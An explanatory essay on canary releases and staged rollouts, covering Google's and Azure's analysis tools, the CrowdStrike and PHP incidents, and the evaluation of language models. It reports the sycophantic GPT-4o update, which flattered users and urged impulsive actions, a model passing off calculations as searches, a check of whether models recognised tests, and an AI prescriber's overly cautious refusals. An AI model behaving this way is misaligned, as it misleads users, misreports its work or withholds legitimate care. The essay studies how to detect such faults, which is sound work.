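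The number of trials is the main limit on testing flight-control software, as Butler and Finelli showed, but rarely on testing a language model. If a program can grade the answers, as with school mathematics, a company can afford enough trials to measure failure rates down to about one in a million, and the main uncertainty is whether the test inputs match those the model will receive in use. If grading takes judgment, grading is usually the main limit, because nobody can afford to have millions of answers graded by hand and an automatic grader may miss whole categories of failure. For a service open to the public, the test inputs are also a limit, however good the grading, because people will use the service in ways that no earlier sample contains.

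A deployer can reduce δ by narrowing the product's scope. A tool that accepts only invoices in a known format will receive fewer unexpected inputs than a general assistant, and the restriction may improve its reliability more than another million tests would. Only live traffic is sure to be a sample from the live distribution.

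## Canary releases: trying a change on a small share of traffic

Google defines a canary release as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change in a live service, followed by an evaluation that helps engineers decide whether to proceed. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because dangerous gases affected the birds sooner than people. If the canary does well, engineers usually begin a staged rollout, extending the change to larger and larger shares of users or machines and checking the results before each increase. Because the requests come from real users, a canary release removes most of the gap δ between test inputs and live ones, leaving only any difference between the canary's users and everyone else.

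### How it differs from similar tests

Companies also split their traffic for A/B tests, which measure what users prefer, for example whether a shorter sign-up form brings in more customers. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", since both methods compare two groups at the same time. But the versions in an A/B test presumably both work, and the company can accept either result. A canary release checks whether a version the company already wants to ship causes damage. It can end once the evidence suggests that the new version is not meaningfully worse, and it should end immediately if the new version is harming people.

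In a shadow run, the old version keeps serving users while the new version receives a copy of each live request. Engineers discard the new version's answers, so no user can get a bad answer from it, but engineers never see how users would have reacted. The copied traffic can also distort the measurements. If both versions share a cache, a store of recently used data, the new version will often find data there that the old one has just loaded, and it will look faster than it is. The problem is worse for a payment service, because engineers must disconnect the shadow copy from the card companies to avoid charging customers twice, and then they are no longer testing the payments.

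In a before-and-after comparison, engineers replace the old version everywhere and compare the new figures with earlier ones. Anything else that changed in the meantime can mislead them. After a Monday release, for example, they may be comparing a working day with a weekend. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an operating-system update on more than 200 clusters of machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Software containers failed on those machines after the update, but they had also been failing before it because of firmware defects unrelated to the change. If a canary and a control run at the same time, a busy Monday or a firmware defect should affect both groups about equally.

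### The procedure

Engineers first choose the population, meaning the machines or users that will receive the change. It should resemble the whole service in its requests and hardware, because an overloaded machine in the canary can make a good version look bad. Assigning whole users rather than single requests usually makes sense. Google points out that an answer from the canary can change what a user asks next, and if that next request goes to the control, the new version has influenced its own comparison group.

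The team then waits for the canary to handle enough traffic to reveal faults. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs when traffic is light may miss them. A service with varied requests needs more traffic than one whose requests are all alike. A team that releases every day cannot run each canary for a week without overlapping them, and Google strongly advises against running several at once.

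When enough data has come in, engineers compare the canary with the control. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If the canary gets only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1% (0.20 × 0.05). This protects users but makes the fault harder to see, because a 1% error rate may look like ordinary noise on a graph of the whole service. Engineers therefore have to record errors separately for each version, so that they can compare the canary's 20% error rate with the control's rate of almost zero.

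Google recommends a few metrics that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and response time, and perhaps no more than a dozen in all. Each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of twelve independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release will fail at least one of them 46% of the time. Engineers should also check that the service meets its fixed targets, because a bad canary can harm the control too, for instance by overloading a database that both use. A comparison could then show little difference between the two groups even though the whole service has gotten worse.

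Finally, they enlarge the canary or revert the change. The first stage can be very small and used only to detect crashes and failed requests, and later stages can include enough traffic to measure subtler effects. Azure's updates go through a staging environment, a canary and a pilot, then to lightly used regions, busier regions, and the rest of the world in two halves.

### How many requests a canary needs

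A few dozen requests are enough to expose a version that fails 20% of the time. Smaller faults take much longer to detect, and the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives an estimate of how much longer:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of requests needed in each group, p₁ is the control's error rate, and p₂ is the higher error rate that engineers want to be able to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5% (the significance level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%:

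n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The difference between the rates is squared, so small differences take many requests to detect. The table is for a hypothetical service that receives 1,000 requests per second and sends 5% of them to the canary.

| Rise in error rate | Requests needed in each group | Time for the canary to receive them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,060 | 21 seconds |
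| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 8 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 9 hours |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 2.35 million | 13 hours |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they are calculated for two groups of equal size, and the control is usually much larger. If the control receives 19 times as many requests as the canary, about 16,100 canary requests are enough to detect the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

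The formula is too optimistic in other ways. It treats every request as independent, but a thousand failures on one machine with a broken disk are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. It also assumes that engineers make a single comparison at the end. Someone who checks every minute and stops at the first significant difference will reject many more than 5% of harmless releases.

### Canary analysis at Google and Microsoft

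Google makes too many changes for people to judge each one from graphs. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the central tool that evaluates hundreds of thousands of these changes a day. A separate release program puts the change on some machines, then sends the tool a list of canary and control machines and the period to compare. The tool needs at least five minutes of data. It runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and returns PASS, FAIL, or NONE if the result is inconclusive. A single failed check fails the evaluation. The developers left out a confidence score because each release program would have needed its own rule for acting on it.

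Teams can let the tool choose the thresholds. It then looks at earlier releases of the same program and disregards a failed check if that check usually fails. This reduces false alarms, but it works only if bad behavior is rare. If a team keeps retrying a harmful release, the tool will eventually treat the harm as normal and pass the release. The tool can also fail an improvement, such as a version that takes twice as long over each request but does a much better job. Engineers have sometimes ignored a FAIL and released a broken version, which Davidovič and Beyer attribute largely to mistrust of complex automation.

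The tool's developers estimate that it has prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also report that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more outages serious enough for a formal review. That comparison is weak evidence, since careful teams may be more likely to adopt such a tool. The developers considered an experiment that would deliberately let some failing releases through, but decided that outages vary too much in severity for the result to be clear.

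Microsoft's tool, Gandalf, also has to identify which change caused a fault. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day when Li and colleagues wrote, and about 45% of its clusters received several on the same day. Gandalf runs two analyses in parallel. The fast one considers only faults within an hour before or after each deployment and takes about five minutes. The slow one covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

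Gandalf first forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, using the past 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then looks for the change responsible. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component that engineers had updated there beforehand, and as a veto in favor of every component they updated afterwards, because an update cannot cause a fault that came before it. With P votes and B vetoes across all machines, a component's score is

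log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Suppose a fault occurs 40 times after an update. If it never occurred before the update, the fraction is 41 and the score is clearly positive. If it had already occurred 30 times, the fraction is 11/31 and the score is negative, so the update is probably not the cause. Gandalf adds up the scores for four time windows and gives the most weight to faults in the first hour. It also rules out an update if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received it. A classifier trained on past deployments then makes a decision based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects. If the decision is "no-go", the rollout stops automatically.

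Li and colleagues report Gandalf's precision (the share of its alarms that were justified) and recall (the share of bad rollouts it caught). In 2018 it caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs customers' virtual machines, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. The recall figure means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so it may leave out smaller failures that Gandalf missed. For the services that manage the cloud, the paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. Gandalf raised 39 alarms there, two of them false, and missed two real problems in more than 1,200 deployments. By the usual formula, recall would be 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. The published 99.8% matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing. Catching 37 of 39 bad rollouts is still a good result, but about one in twenty got through, compared with the one in 500 that 99.8% recall would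 mean.

### A file that bypassed the canary

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike used staged rollouts for some changes to its Falcon program but not others. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released rules for detecting new kinds of attack in separate data files, without those stages, so that it could respond quickly. Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel, and on July 19 one of these files crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at 8.5 million.

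CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because every earlier rule of this type, and all twelve automated test cases, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. The new file contained a rule that required a particular value in field 21. The program tried to read past the end of the list of values, and the whole system crashed. A validation tool had approved the file because it was built to expect 21 values.

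CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type in March and April without trouble, and it cited them among its reasons for trusting the new ones. But those releases were evidence only about rules with a wildcard in the last field. A canary would have tested the new rule itself. Machines crashed the next time Windows sent the program a relevant notification, so running the rule on a small group of machines for a few minutes would very likely have revealed the problem. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

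CrowdStrike's analysis correctly describes the file as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but a program in the kernel acted on the file's contents, so an error in the file could do as much damage as an error in the program. It is safer to stage a change according to the harm it could do, whatever its file type. CrowdStrike now releases these files to a canary first and then to successively wider groups, and lets customers decide when to receive them.

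### When waiting is dangerous

CrowdStrike had skipped the stages because attackers can exploit a weakness while the security update that addresses it is delayed. PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, had the same problem in October 2026, when two flaws allowed an attacker without a login to run code on a server. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation told all PHP users to update immediately.

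Caution had already delayed the fix for one flaw. A PHP developer found the first signs of it in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team feared choosing wrongly, and the work stalled repeatedly over months. On August 11, 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the same underlying fault, and Calif's report showed that an attacker could exploit it.

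Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) explains that the release did have a first stage, in which the largest web hosts were to get the fixes before the public. This can protect many sites while few people know about the flaw. A public release is harder to stage, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, which puts servers still waiting for the fix in more danger than before. Two days before the planned date, details of the flaws began to circulate online. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that the leak forced the developers to release the fixes early, and Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) reports that many sites went offline as a precaution.

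Attackers had started even earlier. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first attempts came on October 17, four days before the release, and mass activity began shortly after the release. Yet Whittaker saw no initial wave of mass break-ins, probably in part because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. A few hours' delay probably would not have harmed most sites, but their operators could not have known that on October 21.

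A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose engineers hold a fix back from most of their servers for T hours while a canary runs. The wait is worthwhile if

q × d × B > r × T × A

where q is the chance that the fix does serious damage, d is the chance that the canary reveals it, and B is the cost of that damage to a server. On the other side, r is the hourly chance that an attacker breaks into an unprotected server, and A is the cost of a break-in. As a made-up example, let q be 1% and d 80%, and let a break-in cost 50 times as much as a bad fix. If attackers break into one unprotected server in 100,000 per hour, engineers can justify a wait of up to 16 hours. If they break into one in 1,000 per hour, the limit is about ten minutes.

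Urgency is a good reason to shorten the stages of a release, but rarely to skip them all. Even ten minutes is enough for a small canary to reveal a fix that crashes servers, and updating takes time anyway. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it was in place. Azure faced a similar emergency in early 2018, when it had to protect millions of machines against the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. It deployed the update quickly but kept monitoring it. Microsoft adjusted Gandalf to miss as few problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate them.

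Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that a further PHP release on November 19 had to correct an incomplete fix for the October flaws. Operators could not have used a canary to find out whether the earlier fix worked, because a server with a security hole still delivers web pages normally, and its error rate and response time don't reveal the hole.

### Five premises

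A canary release protects users from a harmful change only if the harm occurs in the canary population, is frequent enough to detect, shows up quickly in a metric, and can be undone.

Metrics reveal harm only if someone has chosen to measure the right things. Davidovič and Beyer found that good measures of a service's health are "surprisingly rare". Gandalf missed one bad deployment because logs were incomplete, and another because the faulty component reported only generic timeouts. Many failures produce no error. An online shop that displays the wrong price still delivers the page, and OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering without causing it to crash.

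Some harm appears too late for a short canary to detect. In one Azure rollout, an update to networking software caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after installation because the update script did not account for one hardware revision. A canary that ended after an hour would have missed the crashes, but Gandalf's slow analysis linked them to the update.

Detecting rare harm takes a lot of traffic. If a version fails once in a million requests, the 50-request-per-second canary described above will fail once every five and a half hours on average. Detecting that this rate has doubled would take about 23.5 million requests in each group, or more than five days.

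A fault can also depend on conditions that the canary doesn't include. An update to Azure's disk service passed all its early stages, then failed in a region in southern France, where it exposed an incompatibility with another component. Gandalf was still monitoring the rollout, so the fault reached only three customer subscriptions. The same risk arises when the canary consists of volunteers, who may use a product differently from other customers.

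Reinstalling the old version often restores the service after a rise in errors, although it cannot undo every kind of harm. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and it took until July 29 for about 99% of its Windows installations to be online again. Engineers also cannot take back a leaked document. When a change could do harm that cannot be undone, a canary limits how many people are harmed but does not protect those in it, so a shadow run is the safer first step.

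## Canary releases of language models

A provider can put a new language model through a canary release like any other program, and crashes and slow answers show up as quickly as they do in other services. Harmful content is harder to catch. A canary release can detect it only if the harm affects a metric, appears while the canary is still running, occurs often enough to measure, and affects the people who received the new version. Each of these conditions can fail for a language model, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a harmful update whose metrics had looked good.

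### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, a model OpenAI served in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the fault arose and why nobody stopped it.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the handling of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the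 main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The finished model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by measures such as ratings and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

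OpenAI also has experienced staff talk with each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the concerns of these few testers against favorable numbers, and launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

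The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. The company added tests for sycophancy, promised to give its testers' impressions more weight, and planned to run an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed something odd had little reason to connect it with a new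 version.

### Why the ratings favored the fault

A fault in ordinary software, such as losing customers' orders, seldom improves the metrics that engineers monitor. But OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly to earn good ratings, then used ratings to help decide whether the training had worked. Any behavior that won undeserved approval would therefore raise both the training reward and the test result.

In a made-up example, one rated answer in ten is about a personal plan with a serious flaw. The old model points out the flaw, and 60% of the ratings for those answers are positive. The new model praises the plan, and 90% are positive. If 80% of the ratings for all other answers are positive under both models, the overall figure rises from 78% to 81%. About 2,800 ratings in each group are enough to detect this rise, according to the formula for comparing two proportions. A larger canary would make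 engineers more confident that the new model is better, even though it is worse.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that a reward based on user ratings was probably too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to optimize the simplest one. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A rater has less reason to enjoy praise for someone else's business plan.

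Lambert also asks whether the new model might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test correctly showed that the new model was better on average. The test measured which version users preferred, and the mistake was to treat that preference as evidence that the new version did no harm. Comparing the versions by topic would not have fixed this, because in the example above the ratings rise most in the conversations where the model does harm.

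A better check needs a measure that played no part in training, such as a reviewer who compares answers with a written standard. OpenAI had such a standard in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The testers' impressions were also independent of the ratings, which is a good reason to take them seriously even though they were vague and came from a few people. But Lambert notes that slightly strange models are common, so a company that blocked a launch after every vague complaint would release very little. The sensible response to a complaint like "slightly off" is to delay the launch until the company knows what the testers noticed and has a way to measure it.

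### Harm that takes time

In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One flattering answer may do no damage, but someone who hears for two months that a failing business is about to succeed may lose their savings, and the provider may never find out. A three-day canary can detect the flattery if somebody measures it, but it ends too soon to detect a loss that takes months to develop.

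A longer canary helps detect harm that appears only after weeks, but providers change their models often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so a three-month canary would overlap with the next update.

A long wait also keeps users on the old version, which may be the worse one. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for conventional prediction models, which have to be retrained as the world changes. Their canary could compare the old model with the retrained one only after the correct answers arrived, and by then the data might have shifted again. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary from their method improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 data streams they tested.

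That finding does not apply well to language models. Retraining a language model costs far more than a wrong answer, and the study gave every wrong prediction the same cost, although one chatbot answer can do far more damage than another. The study does show that a canary can cost more than it saves when mistakes cost little and a replacement model is always available.

A provider can avoid some of the delay by releasing the new model widely while keeping a small random group on the old one for several months. This doesn't protect the first users, but it keeps a control group for detecting slow harms. A control is needed because rates of misbehavior change even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the system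 prompt may explain part of this variation.

### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new model has doubled the rate of a severe harm, such as recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, from one conversation in a million to two. By the earlier calculation, the provider needs 23.5 million conversations in each group, assuming it can flag every harmful conversation and no others.

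A real classifier also flags some harmless ones. Let f be the share of harmless conversations that it flags, and suppose that it still catches every harmful one. The flagged rates in the two groups are then about f + p₁ and f + p₂. The difference between them is still one in a million, but the false flags add random variation that hides it. When f is much larger than the harm rates,

n ≈ 7.85 × 2f(1 − f) / (p₂ − p₁)²

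For f = 1%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0198 / 10^-12, or about 1.6 × 10^11.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 39 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 160 billion |

If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 held ten conversations a week, a canary release to 1% of users would handle 50 million conversations a week. At that rate, it would take a little over three days to collect 23.5 million conversations and about 60 years to collect 160 billion.

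More traffic alone would not be enough, because the calculation assumes that the classifier wrongly flags the same share of conversations in both groups. A new model writes differently from the old one, and if its style raised the share of false flags from 1% to 1.0001%, the result would look like a doubling of the harm.

People can read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms. With a classifier that wrongly flags 1%, two groups of 23.5 million conversations produce about 470,000 false flags and 70 real cases. At two minutes each, reading them would take nearly 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. A large provider could do this for one severe harm, but not for every kind of harm at every release. A second language model could discard many of the false flags before people read them, as long as it does not share the classifier's mistakes. A deployer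 whose product handles 10,000 conversations a day would need almost 13 years to collect the two groups, even with a perfect oracle.

Many other kinds of misbehavior are common enough for a canary release to detect. OpenAI's automatic graders flagged fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. They flagged problems with emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000, compared with 12.6 for the previous model in the study, GPT-5.2. Detecting a rise of that size takes about 92,000 replies in each group, or somewhat more if many come from the same users.

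### Who is in the canary

One advantage of a canary release over any prepared test is that it tests the model with a random sample of real users, who have their own habits, languages and stored memories. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Lambert points out that testing such features offline would require inventing users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible.

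Random samples can still miss small groups. If flattery is dangerous for one user in 100,000, for example because of a mental illness, a canary of 50,000 users has a 61% chance of including no such users. People who plan to misuse a model may also not try until it is widely available and others have published ways around its safeguards.

An opt-in phase such as OpenAI's "alpha" selects people who want to give feedback. They know the model is new and can describe what bothers them, so they may notice faults that ratings hide. They are also likely to be more enthusiastic and experienced than most users, so their reports can reveal problems but are a poor basis for estimating how often other users will encounter them.

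A provider's canary may include nobody who uses the model as a particular deployer does. A smooth release to chatbot users is weak evidence that the new version will work for a company that extracts totals from invoices. That company can run its own canary if the provider keeps the old and new versions available at the same time, but if the provider changes the model behind an unchanged name, the company has no control group.

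### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations through a candidate model works like a shadow run on stored requests. It avoids the problem with the GPT-4o ratings because its measure does not depend on whether a user would have enjoyed the candidate's answer.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares replay with a test the company already uses in launch decisions, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases reported in the accompanying paper, the real rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

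For GPT-5.4, replay had less of an advantage over a simpler forecast that assumed every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, so the old figures for them were hard to beat. Replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories with larger changes. These categories matter most when deciding whether to release a model, although nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

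Some predictions were badly wrong. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as searches, as GPT-5.1 had done, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from live traffic had to come from the artificial setting, such as tools that responded differently. Most of the largest errors came from this setting. Without them, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

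For emotional reliance, replay predicted that the rate would fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but it rose to 32.1. This may be partly because replay generates only one reply and cannot show how a user responds to it over many turns. That explanation is uncertain, since OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns in preliminary experiments. A canary would have measured the rise directly, but only by exposing some users to it.

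The researchers also searched for kinds of misbehavior that were not yet on their list, and calculated how common a new kind would have to be for them to be confident of finding it. In about 700,000 replies, a behavior that occurs once in 35,000 appears 20 times on average, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If the audit detects everything that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, the chance of missing one or more that are at least this common is at most 5%. The assumption about the audit is the weak point, because the evidence for its sensitivity comes from a single case, the calculator behavior in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common.

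Replay would probably have produced many sycophantic answers from the GPT-4o update, since the behavior was widespread, but detecting them would have depended on what the graders checked for. A grader that looked for false statements or dangerous instructions might have passed an answer that warmly endorsed a bad decision.

The stored conversations also leave out much of what people do with the models. The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that connects directly to the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A deployer with its own product would do better to replay its own records, if it can do so without violating its users' privacy.

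Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on the world. An unreleased model that reran last month's coding sessions with real tools could delete files or leak data. OpenAI instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

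The candidate models rarely recognized replayed conversations as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of live ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in every traditional evaluation. Replay therefore makes it much more reasonable to assume that a component behaves in testing as it does in use.

Outside auditors do not have the provider's records. When OpenAI's researchers instead used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from the public data are accurate enough to reveal a large problem, but probably not to show whether one release is slightly safer than another.

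### Utah's prescription pilot

When mistakes could injure people, a company can have experts check every answer at first, then reduce the checks in stages. Utah's state government approved such a plan in October 2026 for an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes topical acne treatments. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the system examines photographs and a medical history, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Doctors are involved in each of the first 100 prescriptions. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months, states that it is not an endorsement, and forbids the company to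 disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs.

During the first stage, the pilot resembles a shadow run because a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. From the 101st prescription, patients are exposed to the system's own decisions. The 3/n rule gives the tightest upper bound on the error rate that an error-free record could establish at each point. The last row assumes doctors have reviewed a further 1,000 sampled prescriptions.

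| Prescriptions reviewed without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of such a record if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 22% |

Even if the first stage turned up no errors, almost three in every hundred prescriptions could thus still be wrong. That may be good enough to continue with a skin cream, especially since the doctors' earlier checks would have exposed any gross fault, but not with a drug that can kill. Limiting the pilot to mild and moderate acne probably protects patients more than the review of 500 prescriptions does. If doctors checked one case in ten and found no errors, the system would have to issue about 300,000 prescriptions before the checks could support an upper limit of one error in 10,000.

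These limits also depend on doctors recognizing every error. An earlier Utah pilot, in which a Doctronic system renews existing prescriptions, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The first doctor to review a case agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. In the other cases, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the recommended renewals had the approval of at least one doctor.

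If doctors also objected to 3% of Nolla's prescriptions, the chance of no objections in the first 100 would be only 5%. Acne treatment may well produce fewer disputes. But an evaluator has to decide before the pilot starts which disagreements count as errors, or the company could explain away each one as it arises. Doctronic's own doctors did the review, and Utah has since begun an independent one.

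The doctors in the Doctronic pilot judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the system had collected. If the system failed to ask about an allergy, a doctor might see nothing wrong. Following up with patients some weeks later could reveal such errors, along with reactions that begin only after treatment.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes larger stages for Doctronic, with 250 patients reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Clean records would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after all 1,250 patients. Those limits would apply only to the version of the system that the doctors reviewed. Reviewers called 31% of the system's refusals on clinical grounds overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company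 could tune the system to approve more renewals. That change should restart the count of clean prescriptions, as a repair does.

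## Performance regression testing of operating system kernel updates

A canary release reveals a fault by exposing some users to it. Regression testing can find many faults earlier by comparing the old and new versions on the same prepared workload. For an operating system kernel, this comparison has to cover speed as well as correctness, because an update can pass every functional test and still slow down a whole fleet of servers.

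### Why nobody can calculate a kernel's speed

Programs make system calls to ask the kernel to read files, send data over a network or supply memory. Nearly every program relies on these calls, so a slower kernel makes nearly all software more expensive to run. Belov (2026), in *How to track Mainline Linux Kernel Performance in Cloud Environments*, calculates that after a 5% slowdown, a company with 10,000 servers needs about 500 more to do the same work.

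Engineers cannot work out a kernel's speed from its code alone, because the time an operation takes also depends on the hardware and on what else is running. For example, *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* (2018) describes how a kernel may move a running program from one processor core to another to balance the load. The program's data must then move to the new core's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

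A change that looks harmless in the code can slow the kernel. Linux 4.7 introduced a security measure that randomizes the order in which the kernel hands out pieces of memory. The kernel does the same job as before, but related data no longer sits close together, so the processor finds less of it in the cache. *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2019) found that this slowed the creation of a large process by 37%, and by more on a laptop with a faster processor and slower memory. Automatic code analysis does not catch every slowdown. *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta* (2022) reports that some reached the company's live services despite several code checkers and a comprehensive set of performance tests.

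A performance regression makes a program use more time, memory or electricity to produce the same result, whereas a functional regression makes it crash or give a wrong result. Engineers can mistake workload drift for a performance regression. If a photo service uses 5% more processor time after a kernel update, the update may be the cause, or users may have started uploading larger photos that week. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta separates the two by tracking the most requests one server can handle and the total number that arrive. A drop in the number a server can handle suggests a regression, while a rise in the total means that demand has grown.

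### Seven years of Linux on one server

A fixed workload removes drift, because every version does the same work. Ren and colleagues timed 13 core kernel operations on 36 versions of Linux, from 3.0 to 4.20, on the same server. They repeated each measurement 10,000 times, sorted the results, and took the lowest value from the first series of five in which neighboring values differed by no more than 5%. This method filters out interference from background activity, but it would also hide a change that made an operation slow only occasionally.

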